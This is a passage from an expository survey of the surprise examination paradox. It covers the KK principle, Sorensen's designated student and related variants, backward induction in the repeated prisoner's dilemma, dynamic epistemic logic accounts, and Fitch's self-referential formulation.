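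They explain the failure of KK with an example adapted from Kripke. You slip the queen of hearts into a deck, near the middle. You know that it is not the top card, and probably that it is not among the first few. But you also know that you could not rule out that the card directly above the queen is the queen. Consider the longest run of cards from the top that you know does not contain the queen. If you knew that you knew this, you could infer that the next card is not the queen either, and the run would not have been the longest. So you know that the run does not contain the queen, but you do not know that you know it.

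A defender of KK will deny that the student knows the announcement. Pitcovski and Spectre answer that the teacher is honest and knows the date, and that nothing in the announcement has the form "P, but you do not know that P". They think it unreasonable to say that students can know the original surprise exam announcement but not this one.

That reply is less decisive than it looks. In the two-box puzzle, an honest and well-informed speaker also tells the searcher a truth that the searcher cannot know. If the KK principle is correct, we can prove that the new announcement is another such case, whatever its form. The defender of KK can add that the students still learn something from the announcement, for instance that the exam is not in the first week. But he also has to say that they do not know the rest of it when the exam is on day 60 and none of them could have ruled out day 59. This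 makes the announcement a better argument against KK than the glimpse, where the pupils can rely only on their own estimate of their eyesight.

### Where the argument fails with boxes and promises

Much of the dispute over retention assumes that an exam on the last day could be a surprise. This is doubtful when the event is inevitable, and Holliday's *Simplifying the Surprise Exam* locates the mistake differently in different cases. If an inevitable event has only two possible days, the mistake is to assume that the student knows the announcement. If there are more than two days, he can know it and is right to exclude the last day, but he is wrong to go on from there to exclude the earlier ones. If the event is promised, even the exclusion of the last day, which Levy attacks, is open to question.

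The egg puzzle supports his diagnoses for cases where the event is inevitable. With two boxes, the proof that the searcher never knew the remark about his ignorance does not assume that he will still know it later, so it holds whether or not we accept retention or the KK principle. With three boxes, he can know the remark and rightly exclude the third box, but he cannot then exclude the second, because he would no longer know the remark after finding the first box empty.

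The argument of Murzi and colleagues does not apply directly to the searcher with three boxes, but a similar one does. They say that the student goes wrong as soon as he excludes the last day. The searcher is right to exclude the third box, because an egg there would not surprise anyone. But retention then leads him to exclude the second box, before he has used KK, and the egg may be there. One could again keep retention by denying that he knew the remark if the egg was in the second box. He would then know it at the start only if the egg was in the first box, which is a serious drawback when there are just three boxes.

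### Expecting the wrong day

In *Knowledge-of-own-factivity, the definition of surprise, and a solution to the Surprise Examination*, Aldini, Alexander and Graziani keep retention and let the student know the announcement throughout the week. They question the definition of surprise and the assumption, at lines 8 and 11, that the student knows his later knowledge will be true.

Someone who knows that the exam will be on Friday, they point out, would be very surprised to get it on Thursday. They therefore count an exam on day i as a surprise if either of two conditions holds:

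- the student does not know on its eve that it is on day i (Dᵢ and not KᵢDᵢ);
- he knows on its eve that it is on some later day j (Dᵢ and KᵢDⱼ, with j later than i).

If knowledge is factive, the second condition can never hold, because nobody can know that the exam is on Friday when it is on Thursday. An outside observer can therefore ignore that condition, but the student can do so only if he knows that his own knowledge is factive.

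Three theorems concern whether the student can count on what he will know later. In all three, the exam is on exactly one day, the student remembers which days had no exam, and retention and closure hold. On the eve of each day, he also knows whatever follows from the assumptions he shares.

- With the ordinary definition of surprise, the assumptions are inconsistent for a week of any length. The proof does not assume factivity.
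- With the wider definition, they are inconsistent for a week of any length if knowledge is factive and the student knows that it is.
- With the wider definition, they are consistent for every week of three or more days if knowledge is factive but the student knows on each eve only that what he knew on earlier eves was true.

The third result does not extend to weeks of one or two days. It still holds when a version of the KK principle is added, which Aldini and colleagues take as further evidence that KK is not the cause of the paradox.

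In the model for the consistent case, the exam is on some day m that is neither the last day nor the day before it, and the student knows only what the assumptions require him to know. On the eve of day m he does not know that the exam is the next day, because he cannot exclude another possibility. In that possibility, the exam is on the next-to-last day of the week, and from the eve of day m onwards he "knows" everything, including falsehoods and contradictions. On the eve of the exam he therefore "knows" that it will be on the last day, so by the wider definition it surprises him. This could never happen, because knowledge is factive, but the student has to allow for it because he does not know that his later knowledge will be factive.

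Aldini and colleagues expect the objection that anyone who understands the word "know" understands that knowledge is factive. They answer that K stands for whatever the student can derive from what his teacher tells him. He accepts everything she says, like a robot programmed to believe its owner, and on Monday he cannot rule out that she will contradict herself on Tuesday. If she never does, we can call his conclusions knowledge, but he cannot yet do so himself. Alexander has studied related limits in machines that know their own code.

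A student could reason this way, but it would be unusual. The student in the original puzzle does not worry that his teacher will contradict herself later in the week, and her announcement gives him no reason to.

The example of Friday and Thursday also gives little support to the wider definition. If a student is sure the exam will be on Friday and does not expect it on Thursday, a Thursday exam already surprises him under the ordinary definition, because he does not know on Wednesday evening that it is the next day. The second condition makes a difference only if he "knows" both that the exam is on Thursday and that it is on Friday. Chapman and Butler had made a similar point about students who can deduce contradictory predictions and so have no usable prediction. An exam may surprise such a student, but because his beliefs contradict each other, not because he expected a different day.

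The assumptions of the third theorem also exclude more days than the paper's summary suggests. An exam on the last day would be no surprise, since the student would know by then that no other day was left. He can work this out, so if the exam were on the second-to-last day, he would know that the evening before. It could still be a surprise only if he also "knew" that it was on the last day, which factivity rules out. In a five-day week, the exam must therefore be on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, although a teacher who has merely promised an exam could surprise her class on Thursday. With three boxes, the egg must be in the first one, and the searcher could work that out before opening it if he trusted that his later knowledge would be true.

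## The designated student and other cases of the same form

Retention and the KK principle matter to the surprise examination because the student reasons about what he will know later. In 1982 Sorensen published a version in which nobody has to do that. Robinson Crusoe has five pupils on his island and can examine only one. Chow retells it with five students called Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric.

The teacher lines up the five students in alphabetical order, with Art at the front and Eric at the back. Each student can see the backs of everyone ahead of him, so Eric sees four backs and Art sees none. She shows them four silver stars and one gold star, then secretly puts one star on each student's back. She tells them that the student with the gold star must take the exam, and that he will not know he has the star until they break ranks.

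One of the students objects. Suppose Eric has the gold star. He sees four silver stars, so he knows the gold one is on his own back, and the teacher said this would not happen. So Eric does not have it. Suppose Don has it. He sees three silver stars, so the gold one must be on his back or on Eric's, and he can work out that it is not on Eric's. He would then know that he has it, so Don does not have it either. Carl can rule out the two students behind him in the same way, and Bob can rule out three. Art sees no stars, but he can rule out the other four, so he would know that the gold star is his. The teacher has apparently promised something impossible. The students then break ranks, and Carl is surprised to find that he has the gold star.

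In the original story, the student learns more as days pass without an exam, whereas here the students learn by looking, and those further back see more. Jacquette (1994), in *On the Designated Student and Related Induction Paradoxes*, describes the change as replacing a surprising time with a surprising place. Jacquette calls the variation ingenious and says that Sorensen meant it to avoid solutions that depend on inessential features of the original.

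### The two-day proof with two people

The two-day proof in the previous section needs no new lines to cover this case. Take a line of two, with Art in front of Bob, and read the symbols differently. D₁ now means that Art has the gold star, and D₂ that Bob has it. K₁P means that Art knows P, and K₂P that Bob knows P. The announcement A becomes:

- (a) Art or Bob has the gold star.
- (b) If Art has it, he does not know that he has it.
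- (c) If Bob has it, he does not know that he has it, but he does know that Art does not.

The first seven lines now prove that if Bob knows the announcement, he does not have the gold star. Art can go through that proof himself. The other nine lines derive a contradiction from K₁K₂A, which now means that Art knows that Bob knows the announcement.

In the original story, this assumption needed support from retention and the KK principle. Art needs neither, because he heard the teacher and knows that Bob was standing right behind him and heard her too. People often learn what others know in this way. As Sorensen points out, it matters that she spoke to everyone at once. If she had whispered the announcement to each student separately, each might have known it without knowing that the others did, and Art could not have retraced Bob's reasoning.

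The proof also raises a problem for the solution of Aldini and colleagues. Their student does not know that what he will know later is true, because his teacher might contradict herself later in the week. But at the corresponding step, Art relies on the truth of what Bob knows now. Both have heard the same announcement, and the teacher has finished speaking.

### Who can know the announcement

Sorensen concluded that neither retention nor the KK principle can be the source of the paradox. This is a strong argument against those who reject KK. Williamson could reply that knowing what someone else knows also requires a margin for error. But the students are standing within earshot of a clear announcement, and it is hard to see why a few layers of knowledge about who heard it should use up that margin.

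Those who reject retention have a better answer. On their view, a student who reaches the eve of the last day without an exam cannot know that the announcement is true. A student at the back of the line who sees only silver stars is in a similar position, although no time has passed. Sorensen treats the cases as related, since a blindspot can depend on the person as well as on the time. He thinks Wright and Sudbury were right to reject retention but wrong to think that this alone solved the paradox.

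Sorensen's own 1982 solution relies on the difference between a group and its members. Suppose Eric complains that the cafeteria's food is not nutritious, and the student council, on which he sits, finds that he is mistaken. The council knows that Eric mistakenly believes the food is not nutritious, but Eric cannot know this about himself. Sorensen argues that the class can likewise know the teacher's announcement even if one of its members cannot, and that it is a fallacy of division to infer that every member knows it.

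Sorensen also rejects the first elimination. He says that if Eric sees four silver stars, he cannot know that the announcement is true, and without other evidence he cannot know that he has the gold star. This is plausible if the students have only Crusoe's word that he will hand out the stars as he said. In Chow's telling, however, they have seen the five stars and know that each of them now has one on his back, so Eric could work out the colour of his star however little he trusted the teacher. Like the egg, the gold star is an inevitable event, and the student who objects is right to rule out Eric if the announcement is true.

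We can now check which students can know that the announcement is true. Suppose that Art, Bob and Carl trust the teacher and rule out Eric whenever the stars they see haven't already ruled him out. Don can do the same unless he sees three silver stars. If he ruled out Eric in that case, he would know that he has the gold star himself, and the announcement would be false. So he has to leave open whether the gold star is on his back or Eric's, and a gold star on his own back would therefore surprise him, as the teacher said. A gold star on Art, Bob or Carl would also surprise the student wearing it, since none of the three can rule out Don.

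In the story, Carl has the gold star. Don and Eric can see it, and they know that Carl cannot tell that he has it. All five students therefore know that the announcement is true. But Carl does not know that Don knows this, because for all Carl can tell, Don sees three silver stars. So the students can all know that the announcement is true without all knowing that they all know it. The elimination argument correctly rules out Eric but fails to rule out Don.

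In this solution, closure, factivity and the KK principle all hold, and no one loses any knowledge. If the gold star were on Don, everyone but Don would know that the announcement was true, which fits Sorensen's remark about groups. With Carl as the designated student, the solution does not rely on the class knowing something that one of its members doesn't.

The drawback is an odd difference between Art and Don. If Don has the gold star, he has seen three more stars than Art and trusts the teacher just as much, yet he cannot rule out Eric, while Art can. Sorensen was willing to accept such consequences, and he also argues on other grounds that ideal reasoners can disagree.

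### Olin and Ramachandran

Doris Olin's *The prediction paradox* (1986) replies to Sorensen's variations. Haikonen (2007), in the Finnish master's thesis *Ennustusparadoksi ja metaparadoksi*, sums up her position as the view that someone can have strong evidence for a claim without being justified in believing it. In the line of students, if Don sees only silver stars, he can have the same reliable testimony as Art and still not be justified in believing it.

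*Knowledge-to-Fact Reasoning*, by Murali Ramachandran, gives a different diagnosis. Suppose you look at your watch and argue: "I know that it is around four o'clock. I know this only if my watch is reliable. So my watch is reliable." The argument is valid, but nobody can find out this way whether a watch is reliable. Philosophers call such reasoning bootstrapping. Ramachandran extends the point to every argument from a premise about one's own knowledge to a conclusion that is not about knowledge. The student makes such an argument in his first elimination, when he starts from his knowledge that there will be an exam and the claim that he will not know the day, and concludes that the exam is not on Friday. According to Ramachandran, he cannot come to know that conclusion this way.

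The designated student case exposes a gap in this solution, as Ramachandran acknowledges. Art reasons about what Bob knows, and arguments from another person's knowledge are often good. If a nurse tells you that the surgeon knows the operation went well, you can infer that it did. Ramachandran therefore adds the principle that a person cannot gain knowledge from an argument about what someone else knows if his only grounds for its premises are also the other person's only grounds. Art and Bob have the same grounds for believing the announcement, so the principle blocks Art's reasoning. Ramachandran holds that the solution also covers Sorensen's strengthened prediction paradox of 1986 and a paradox of Olin's about justified predictions.

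The principle seems to block too much. In the two-box case, suppose a friend stands next to the searcher, knows everything the searcher knows, and hears the same remark about the searcher's ignorance. The friend reasons that if the egg were in the blue box, the searcher would know this as soon as he found the red one empty, so it must be in the red box. This reasoning leads to no contradiction, since the remark is not about what the friend knows. But the friend has the same grounds as the searcher, so on Ramachandran's principle he cannot know that the egg is in the red box. Ramachandran could accept this, but the friend appears to have made a sound deduction from what a reliable person told him.

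### Several exams, a grid and a volcano

Sorensen had three more variations, meant to show that other features of the story are inessential too.

In the first, the teacher promises more than one surprise, for example two surprise exams in the same week. Once the first exam has taken place, the students can rule out a second surprise by the usual argument. The first exam is then the only possible surprise of the week, and they rule it out in the same way. The argument extends to any number of exams, and to a line of students with several gold stars. But it repeats the original elimination, so it shares any fault in the original.

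The second variation does away with the fixed order of elimination. A player stands somewhere on a grid of nine squares, numbered from left to right:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The player does not know which square he is on. He has two moves, each one step up, down, left or right. If he walks into an outer wall, he feels the bump and stays where he is. From square 3, for example, he can bump into the wall above and then the wall on the right, so he learns that he started from 3. If he starts from square 4, he cannot work out his starting square with any pair of moves.

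Someone tells the player that he is in an undiscoverable position. He rules out the four corners, since two bumps would identify each of them. One bump would then be enough to identify 2, 4, 6 or 8, so he rules those out too. Only 5 is left, so he has discovered his position. But he could have ruled out the squares in a different order. After ruling out the corners and 2, 4 and 8, he can rule out 5, because moving left twice from 5 would end in a bump and moving left twice from 6 would not. He then concludes that he is on 6. Sorensen says there is an argument of this kind for each of the nine squares.

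The paradox arises only if "undiscoverable" means that the player cannot discover his square even with the help of the announcement. If it means that the moves alone will not reveal the square, the announcement is true of squares 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the player learns only that he is not in a corner. This may help him find his square, since a bump on the left then leaves only square 4, but it does not make the announcement false.

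In the third variation, the participants do not know how many alternatives there are. Every fifty years, the inhabitants of an island sacrifice a young woman to the local volcano. The candidates stand blindfolded in a line, holding hands. A woman squeezes the hand of her neighbour on the left if and only if she knows that no one to the neighbour's right is the victim. The chief leads the leftmost woman up to the crater. If she is acceptable, he pushes her in and sends everyone else home. If not, he sends her home and returns for the next. The women know that he will go on until he has sacrificed one of them, and that the victim must not know she is the victim until he throws her in.

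The woman on the far right knows her place because her right hand is free. If the chief came for her, all the others would already have gone home, and she would know that she was the victim. So she cannot be the victim, and she squeezes her neighbour's hand. The neighbour then knows that no one to her right is the victim. She too would know her fate if the chief came for her, so she passes the signal on. When the signal reaches the woman on the far left, no possible victim remains.

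The women in the middle know only that there are at least three in the line. They all make the same deduction, whereas in the line of students Bob has to retrace Carl's reasoning about Don. But the elimination can't begin unless someone can tell that she is last.

The variations remove these assumptions one at a time. Sorensen wrote later in the dissertation that the grid and the volcano still depend on retention, and that his solution to the other cases also covers them. The variations therefore may not all rest on one mistake. Some writers find a weakness in the first or second step of the elimination, while others think that its assumptions become gradually less secure as they accumulate. Haikonen suggests that both may be right. The faulty step may differ between variations, while people make the mistake each time because a premise is easy to overlook.

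### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other has chosen. With suitable numbers, each player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, you get 1 more by defecting. If both players follow this reasoning, they get nothing, although each could have had 2.

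Cooperation looks more attractive if the game has several rounds and the players remember what happened. Suppose there are three rounds, and the other player cooperates in the first and then copies your previous move. If you always defect, you get 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If you cooperate twice and then defect, you get 2, 2 and 3, a total of 7.

But suppose both players are rational and know there are exactly three rounds. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both know this in advance, so neither expects to gain anything in the third round by cooperating in the second, and they defect in the second round as well. The same applies to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, works for any number of rounds, as long as the players know which is the last.

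According to Chow, Sorensen argued in *Blindspots* (1988) that this is the same argument as the student's, and substantially revised his analysis of the surprise examination as a result. As Haikonen reports the elimination argument from that book, its premises are that the students know the surprise exam cannot be on the last day, and that if they know it cannot be on a given day, they know it cannot be on the day before. Replacing the days with rounds and the surprise exam with cooperation gives the argument for the game. In both cases, the reasoner also has to predict that somebody will repeat part of his reasoning at a later stage.

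Chow rejects the comparison, and refers to a 1988 paper by Olin on predictions, intentions and the prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion about the game is unwelcome, but it leads to no contradiction. We can prove a precise version of it, that both players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could do better by changing only his own. Suppose that somebody cooperated at some point in an equilibrium, and consider the last round in which this happened. A player who cooperated in that round would have got 1 more by defecting. By also defecting in every later round, he would have got at least 0 in each, which is no less than he got before. So he could have done better, and the strategies were not an equilibrium.

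If two players defect in every round, the game goes as the argument predicted. The student, by contrast, argues that there can be no surprise exam, and the teacher then gives one.

The proof does not show that rational players must choose equilibrium strategies. "The Backward Induction Paradox" (1989), by Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden, questions whether they must by considering what a player should believe after an unexpected move. Suppose that Ann and Ben are both rational, each believes that the other is, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. Ben has worked out that Ann will defect in the first round. When she cooperates instead, he has to give up some of his beliefs. She may not be rational, or she may be rational but expect him to reward cooperation. Either way, he no longer holds the beliefs from which he inferred that she would defect in the second round, and he might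 find it worthwhile to cooperate.

Ann therefore cannot assume before the game that cooperating would be useless. If she cooperates in the first round and Ben defects, she loses 1. If he then cooperates in the second while she defects, she gets 3 and ends the game with 2 instead of nothing. Pettit and Sugden need to show only that the players' shared belief in each other's rationality does not rule out this response from Ben. They argue that the players could not keep all of that belief after a move it had led them to exclude.

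Luc Bovens returned to the comparison with the surprise examination in a 1997 *Analysis* article. Pettit and Sugden's objection does bring the two arguments closer, because Ben relies on beliefs that he might have to give up if Ann cooperated, much as the student relies on an announcement that he might no longer know on the eve of the last day. But the student can get through Monday without an exam and still believe everything the teacher said, whereas Ben has to revise his beliefs as soon as Ann cooperates, even in the first of a hundred rounds.

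## Announcements that stop being true when they are learned

A true announcement from a reliable teacher can become false when a student hears it, so the student may be wrong to keep relying on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* gives an everyday example. A friend tells you that he plays the cello and that you do not know it. If you believe him, you now know that he plays, so the second half of his statement is no longer true. If he repeats the statement a minute later, you can tell him he is wrong.

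Dynamic epistemic logic studies changes of this kind. It represents a person's knowledge as a list of the states of the world he cannot rule out, and he knows a statement if it is true in every state on the list. When he learns something, he crosses out the states in which it was false. Suppose Ann and Bob each draw a card that is either red or white and look only at their own, so there are four possible states. Ann truthfully says hers is red, which removes the two states in which it is white. Bob, who can see his own card, now has one state left and knows both colours, while Ann still has two. The earliest such logic, which Plaza published in 1989, deals with true announcements that everyone hears and accepts.

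In the cello example, you start with two states, one in which your friend plays and one in which he does not. His announcement is true only in the first, so you cross out the second. But in the state that remains, you know that he plays, so his announcement is now false. The logician Jelle Gerbrandy calls this an unsuccessful update. In "The Surprise Examination in Dynamic Epistemic Logic" (2007), he uses it to explain the student's mistake.

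### Using one announcement three times

Suppose a school rule guarantees an exam on one of three days. The student starts with days 1, 2 and 3 open, and crosses out each day that passes without an exam. The teacher then announces S, that the exam will be a surprise. On Gerbrandy's reading, S is about what the student would have known without this announcement. S is true of a day if at least one other day would still have been open on the eve of that day.

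| Exam on | Open on its eve without S | Surprise? | Open on its eve once he has learned S | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 1, 2 | Yes |
| Day 2 | 2, 3 | Yes | 2 | No |
| Day 3 | 3 | No | (ruled out) | |

If the exam is on day 3, S is false, so a student who learns S can rule out day 3. If the exam is on day 2, he will then know this the evening before, because day 3 was the only other day left. So for an exam on day 2, S is true when the teacher says it but becomes false once the student learns it.

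In the elimination argument, the student rules out day 3 and then applies S again to the two remaining days. He finds that an exam on day 2 would not be a surprise and rules it out, then does the same with day 1. Gerbrandy accepts only the elimination of day 3. The teacher made one announcement, about what the student knew before she spoke, but the student treats it as three, each about what he knows after the previous one.

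The student tacitly assumes that once he has learned S, S is still true and he knows it. In this example he cannot know S afterwards, whichever day the exam is on. If it is on day 1, S is still true, but he cannot rule out day 2, and S would now be false if the exam were on day 2. He knows only that S was true when the teacher said it.

In a longer week, an exam on most days will still be a surprise. With five days, S rules out the last day, but an exam on any of the first three will still surprise a student who believed the teacher.

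This explanation does not depend on time, so it also covers Sorensen's line of students. If Don has the gold star, the announcement is true when the teacher makes it, because Don cannot yet rule out Eric. Once he has heard it, he can rule out Eric, so he knows that the star is his.

The result is different for a promised event, as we can see by adding a fourth state in which there is no exam. Suppose the teacher says in one sentence that there will be an exam and that, as things stand, the student would not know the day on its eve. This is true even if the exam is on day 3, because on the eve he would still have had to allow for no exam. Her sentence therefore removes only the state without an exam, and he cannot rule out any of the three days. But if she first tells him that there will be an exam, lets him take this in, and then says that it will be a surprise, he can rule out day 3. So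 even the first elimination is correct only if she makes the two announcements separately, though most people would hear the same promise either way.

Ramezanian (2013), in *A Constructive Epistemic Logic with Public Announcement (Non-Predetermined Possibilities)*, objects that the exam already has a date in every state on the list, although the teacher may not have chosen one yet. Ramezanian adds states in which neither "the exam is tomorrow" nor "the exam is not tomorrow" is settled, so the teacher can still make either true, and attributes the puzzle to the students' belief that the day is already fixed. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the elimination argument is just as tempting when the egg is already in its box or the gold star is already on somebody's back.

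### What the teacher promised

Gerbrandy's explanation depends on a weak reading of the announcement. Suppose the exam is on day 2 of the three-day week. The student believes the teacher, rules out day 3, sees day 1 pass without an exam, and knows that evening that the exam is the next day. On the weak reading the teacher has still kept her promise, because the exam would have surprised him if she had said nothing, but few students would accept that this is what she promised.

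She could have made the stronger announcement that the exam will be a surprise and will still be one after the student learns that it will be a surprise. In the table, only day 1 meets both conditions. But if he learns this stronger announcement, he knows that the exam is on day 1, and it will not surprise him. She could add that the exam will be a surprise even after he learns the stronger announcement, but no day meets that condition. In a longer week, each such addition rules out one more day from the end, and none guarantees that the exam will still be a surprise once he has learned that addition.

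To cover that effect, she has to say that the exam will be a surprise even after he has heard this very announcement. Gerbrandy considered this reading too, but thought its self-reference made it a genuine paradox, like the sentence "This sentence is false".

Marcoci (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, regards this as one of the weakest points of Gerbrandy's solution, because people naturally read the announcement in the way Gerbrandy sets aside. Marcoci judges solutions by nine conditions, most of them from Wright and Sudbury. He finds that Gerbrandy's solution does well in explaining why the student's reasoning seems plausible and where it goes wrong, and in letting the student learn something from the teacher. It also explains why the trouble arises only when she tells the students, since their parents can learn S without making it false. But the conditions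 also require that the teacher be able to keep her word after she has given it, and in a three-day week she can do so only by holding the exam on the first day.

Marcoci also objects that the solution fails for a one-day week, where S removes the only state and leaves the student with a contradiction. This objection is weaker, because a student who knows that a school rule guarantees an exam tomorrow knows about the exam. A truthful teacher could not announce that the student does not know about it, so a logic of true announcements does not have to cover this case.

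The contradiction is partly deliberate. As Marcoci presents the theory, Gerbrandy does not treat knowledge as factive, and he counts a student who "knows" a contradiction as surprised. These choices let him follow the original story to its end. If the student could learn S and keep it, the student would rule out every day, "know" a contradiction, and be surprised by whatever happened, just as the teacher said. Gerbrandy rejects only the assumption that the student can keep S.

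Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets tried to accommodate the stronger reading by letting the student trust the teacher less. In their version, surprise means that the student did not believe on the eve of the exam that it was the next day. He tries to accept the teacher's announcement completely, then less firmly, but none of these attitudes is consistent. According to Marcoci, the only attitude left is one in which he knows that she was wrong and that the exam will not surprise him whenever it comes. This requires him to believe every evening that the exam is the next day. Marcoci objects that real teachers do surprise their students after saying that they will, and that this teacher has no reason to make an announcement that defeats its own purpose. The student's belief is also wrong on every evening but the last. His final guess is hardly knowledge, so the exam is still a surprise in the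 ordinary sense of the puzzle.

Marcoci's own solution redefines surprise. On this definition, an event surprises someone if he believed that it would not happen, comes to believe otherwise, and did not foresee this change of mind. For classes on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, Marcoci finds two arrangements of the student's beliefs that allow such surprises on more than one day. In one, the student expects the exam on Friday and would be surprised by an exam on Monday or Wednesday. In the other, he expects it on Wednesday and would be surprised by an exam on Monday or Friday.

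This makes the announcement possible, but the new definition no longer fits the original puzzle. In the second arrangement, a Friday exam counts as a surprise because the student was astonished when there was no exam on Wednesday, even though he then has two days to prepare for Friday. Oddly, the student also knows that the teacher will choose a day he believes is not the exam day, yet he keeps expecting the exam on the one day this excludes.

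### The days that survive every repetition

Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández-Duque, in *The Topology of Surprise*, return to the ordinary sense of surprise and take the self-referential reading seriously. They too think that Gerbrandy's version of the announcement is about what would have happened if the teacher had said nothing, whereas someone who says "it will be a surprise" normally allows for the effect of saying so. They also dislike needing a new formula for each length of week. Their replacement comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which points lie close together.

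Their theory includes both the possible states and the observations the student could make. In the three-day week, he can observe that the exam is on day 1 or later, which he already knew, then that it is on day 2 or later, and finally that it is on day 3. A state is isolated if some observation would rule out every other state. Day 3 is isolated from the start, but day 2 is not, because the most the student can learn before an exam on day 2 is that it is on day 2 or later, which leaves day 3 possible.

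Removing the isolated points from a set is an operation that Georg Cantor introduced into mathematics. What remains is called the derivative of the set (strictly, the derivative can also contain points outside the set, but these do not matter here). One elimination by the student is one derivative. If d stands for the operation, then:

- d({1, 2, 3}) = {1, 2}
- d({1, 2}) = {1}
- d({1}) = the empty set

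The first line is Gerbrandy's solution. The other lines are the steps he rejects, each of which is possible because the previous removal isolated a day that was not isolated before. If we repeat the operation until it changes nothing, the part that remains is called the perfect core of the set.

Baltag and colleagues show that the self-referential announcement is true on exactly the days in the perfect core. Let P be the announcement that the exam will be a surprise even after the student has learned P. Learning P leaves open only the days on which P is true, and an exam on any of those days must still be a surprise. So none of those days can be isolated, and the set of them must be its own derivative. In the three-day week, only the empty set meets this condition. If P were true on any days, one of them would be the latest, and the evening before an exam on that day, a student who had learned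 P would know it was coming. The same argument works for every finite week, so P is false whichever day the exam is on.

P is false but not paradoxical, because it has a consistent truth value, which "This sentence is false" lacks. Baltag and colleagues explain the difference by the fact that a larger set never has a smaller derivative, since adding possibilities can only make it harder to identify the actual one. Every operation with this property has a largest set that it leaves unchanged, though that set may be empty. The liar sentence would need a set of states that equals its own complement, and no such set exists.

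In other situations some possibilities survive, and the teacher can truthfully say P. If an exam were certain to come but there were no last day, then on the eve of any day infinitely many days would still be possible. The student could never single one out, and P would be true of all of them. A finite number of states is enough if the student cannot tell them apart. Suppose a sealed envelope contains one of two versions of a test, and the student can find out nothing about which it is before he opens it. His teacher can truthfully tell him that he will not know the version beforehand, even after hearing her say so.

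Baltag and colleagues' example is a point on a line, whose position the student can measure as precisely as he likes but never perfectly. If he knows that the point is at 0 or at one of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, he removes all the fractions, because a good enough measurement would identify any of them. Only 0 remains, and he removes that too. (They also include the fractions 1/n(n + 1) and count three rounds of removal, but those fractions are already in the first family, and two rounds are enough.) If they add every number between 1 and 2 to the possibilities, that whole interval survives, because no measurement can single out a point inside it. The student can then learn from the announcement that the point is in the interval, and the announcement is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is still correct after the person it is about has reacted to it.

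### Was the student's reasoning correct?

On this account, the student is right to repeat the elimination. Baltag and colleagues agree with Quine that a teacher who is known never to lie could not truthfully make the announcement. The student's only mistake is to conclude afterwards that the exam will not surprise him and to stop studying. Once he doubts that his teacher always tells the truth, he loses the premise he needed to exclude even the last day. She may or may not be lying, so he ought to study every evening.

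Gerbrandy and Baltag and colleagues therefore disagree about what the teacher meant, not about the logic. If she meant S, the student was wrong to use it more than once. If she meant P, he was right to, and what she said was false. Gerbrandy keeps the announcement true by reading it as S, the weaker claim. He does describe a real error, which people make whenever they treat "you don't know this" as a lasting fact. But the student in the original story does not make this error, because he is trying to work out what he will know on each eve, with the announcement taken into account.

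The proof that P is false does not settle the matter either, because P is a statement about a student who has learned P. If he hears the teacher but is unsure whether to believe her, he rules out no days, and an exam on day 1 or day 2 would surprise him. The logic cannot represent this case because it treats every announcement as coming from a source that the hearer knows to be infallible.

The basic logic also has retention built in, at least for plain facts such as the date of an exam. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can change his mind in this logic, because a state he has crossed out never comes back. On Sorensen's odd view, the searcher with three boxes breaks this rule by readmitting the third box after finding the first one empty. So the remark about his ignorance can be true of the first two boxes even when its own effect is taken into account. Baltag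 and colleagues have proved that it cannot be true for a searcher who never readmits a box he has ruled out.

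## Announcements that refer to their own consequences

Every solution so far has depended on what the student knows, and people disagree about what knowledge requires. In "The Paradox of the Unexpected Examination" (1958), R. Shaw replaced knowledge with deduction, so that an exam is a surprise if the student cannot deduce its date beforehand. Whether a date follows from a set of premises does not depend on anyone's memory or trust, and a computer program could check it as well as a pupil could.

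We still have to settle which premises the student may use. Chow compares three versions of the announcement, and in each the student may also use the fact that there has been no exam so far.

- (a) There will be an exam next week, and the student cannot deduce its date in advance from no other premises at all.
- (b) There will be an exam next week, and he cannot deduce its date in advance from the premise that there will be an exam next week.
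- (c) There will be an exam next week, and he cannot deduce its date in advance using this very announcement as a premise.

Logic alone never determines the date of an exam, so (a) is true of an exam on any day, including Friday, and the elimination argument cannot start.

With (b), the student can rule out Friday but no earlier day. If there has been no exam by Thursday evening, he can deduce a Friday exam from the premise that there is an exam that week, so (b) rules out Friday. To rule out Thursday as well, he would have to use the fact that the exam won't be on Friday in his deduction on Wednesday evening. He learned that fact from (b) as a whole, but (b) concerns only what he can deduce from the premise that there is an exam that week. An exam on Thursday is therefore still a surprise in this sense, as it was on Gerbrandy's reading.

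To continue his argument, the student needs the announcement itself among his premises, which gives (c). Shaw noticed this and blamed the paradox on the announcement's reference to itself. Chow agrees that a mathematician would immediately reject a self-referential definition. But sentences can refer to themselves harmlessly, as "This sentence has five words" does, and logicians have a standard method for constructing self-referential sentences in arithmetic.

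### Fitch's two-day sentence

The logician Frederic Fitch used this method in "A Goedelized Formulation of the Prediction Paradox" (1964) to write (c) as a formula for a two-day week. Call his sentence F. It is true if exactly one of these two conditions holds:

- D₁ is true, and "if F, then D₁" is not provable;
- D₂ is true, and "if F and not D₁, then D₂" is not provable.

The second condition includes "not D₁" because on the eve of day 2 the student has seen day 1 pass without an exam.

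F appears in its own definition, which looks circular. Kurt Gödel had solved this problem in proving his incompleteness theorems. He gave every formula, and every list of formulas, a number from which it can be recovered. A proof is a list of formulas that obeys certain rules, and checking the rules is mechanical, so it can be done by calculating with the numbers. "Formula 5,000 is provable" then becomes the arithmetical statement that some number stands in a certain calculable relation to 5,000.

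To make the sentence refer to itself, Fitch writes the two conditions with a variable x. Where F should appear, he puts the description "the sentence that results from putting the number x into formula number x". This formula has a number, say h. He then replaces x with h. The resulting sentence is about whatever results from putting h into formula number h, which is the sentence itself. It refers to itself by a description, as a man could refer to himself as "the tallest person in the room" instead of "I".

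We can now follow the student's argument as a proof.

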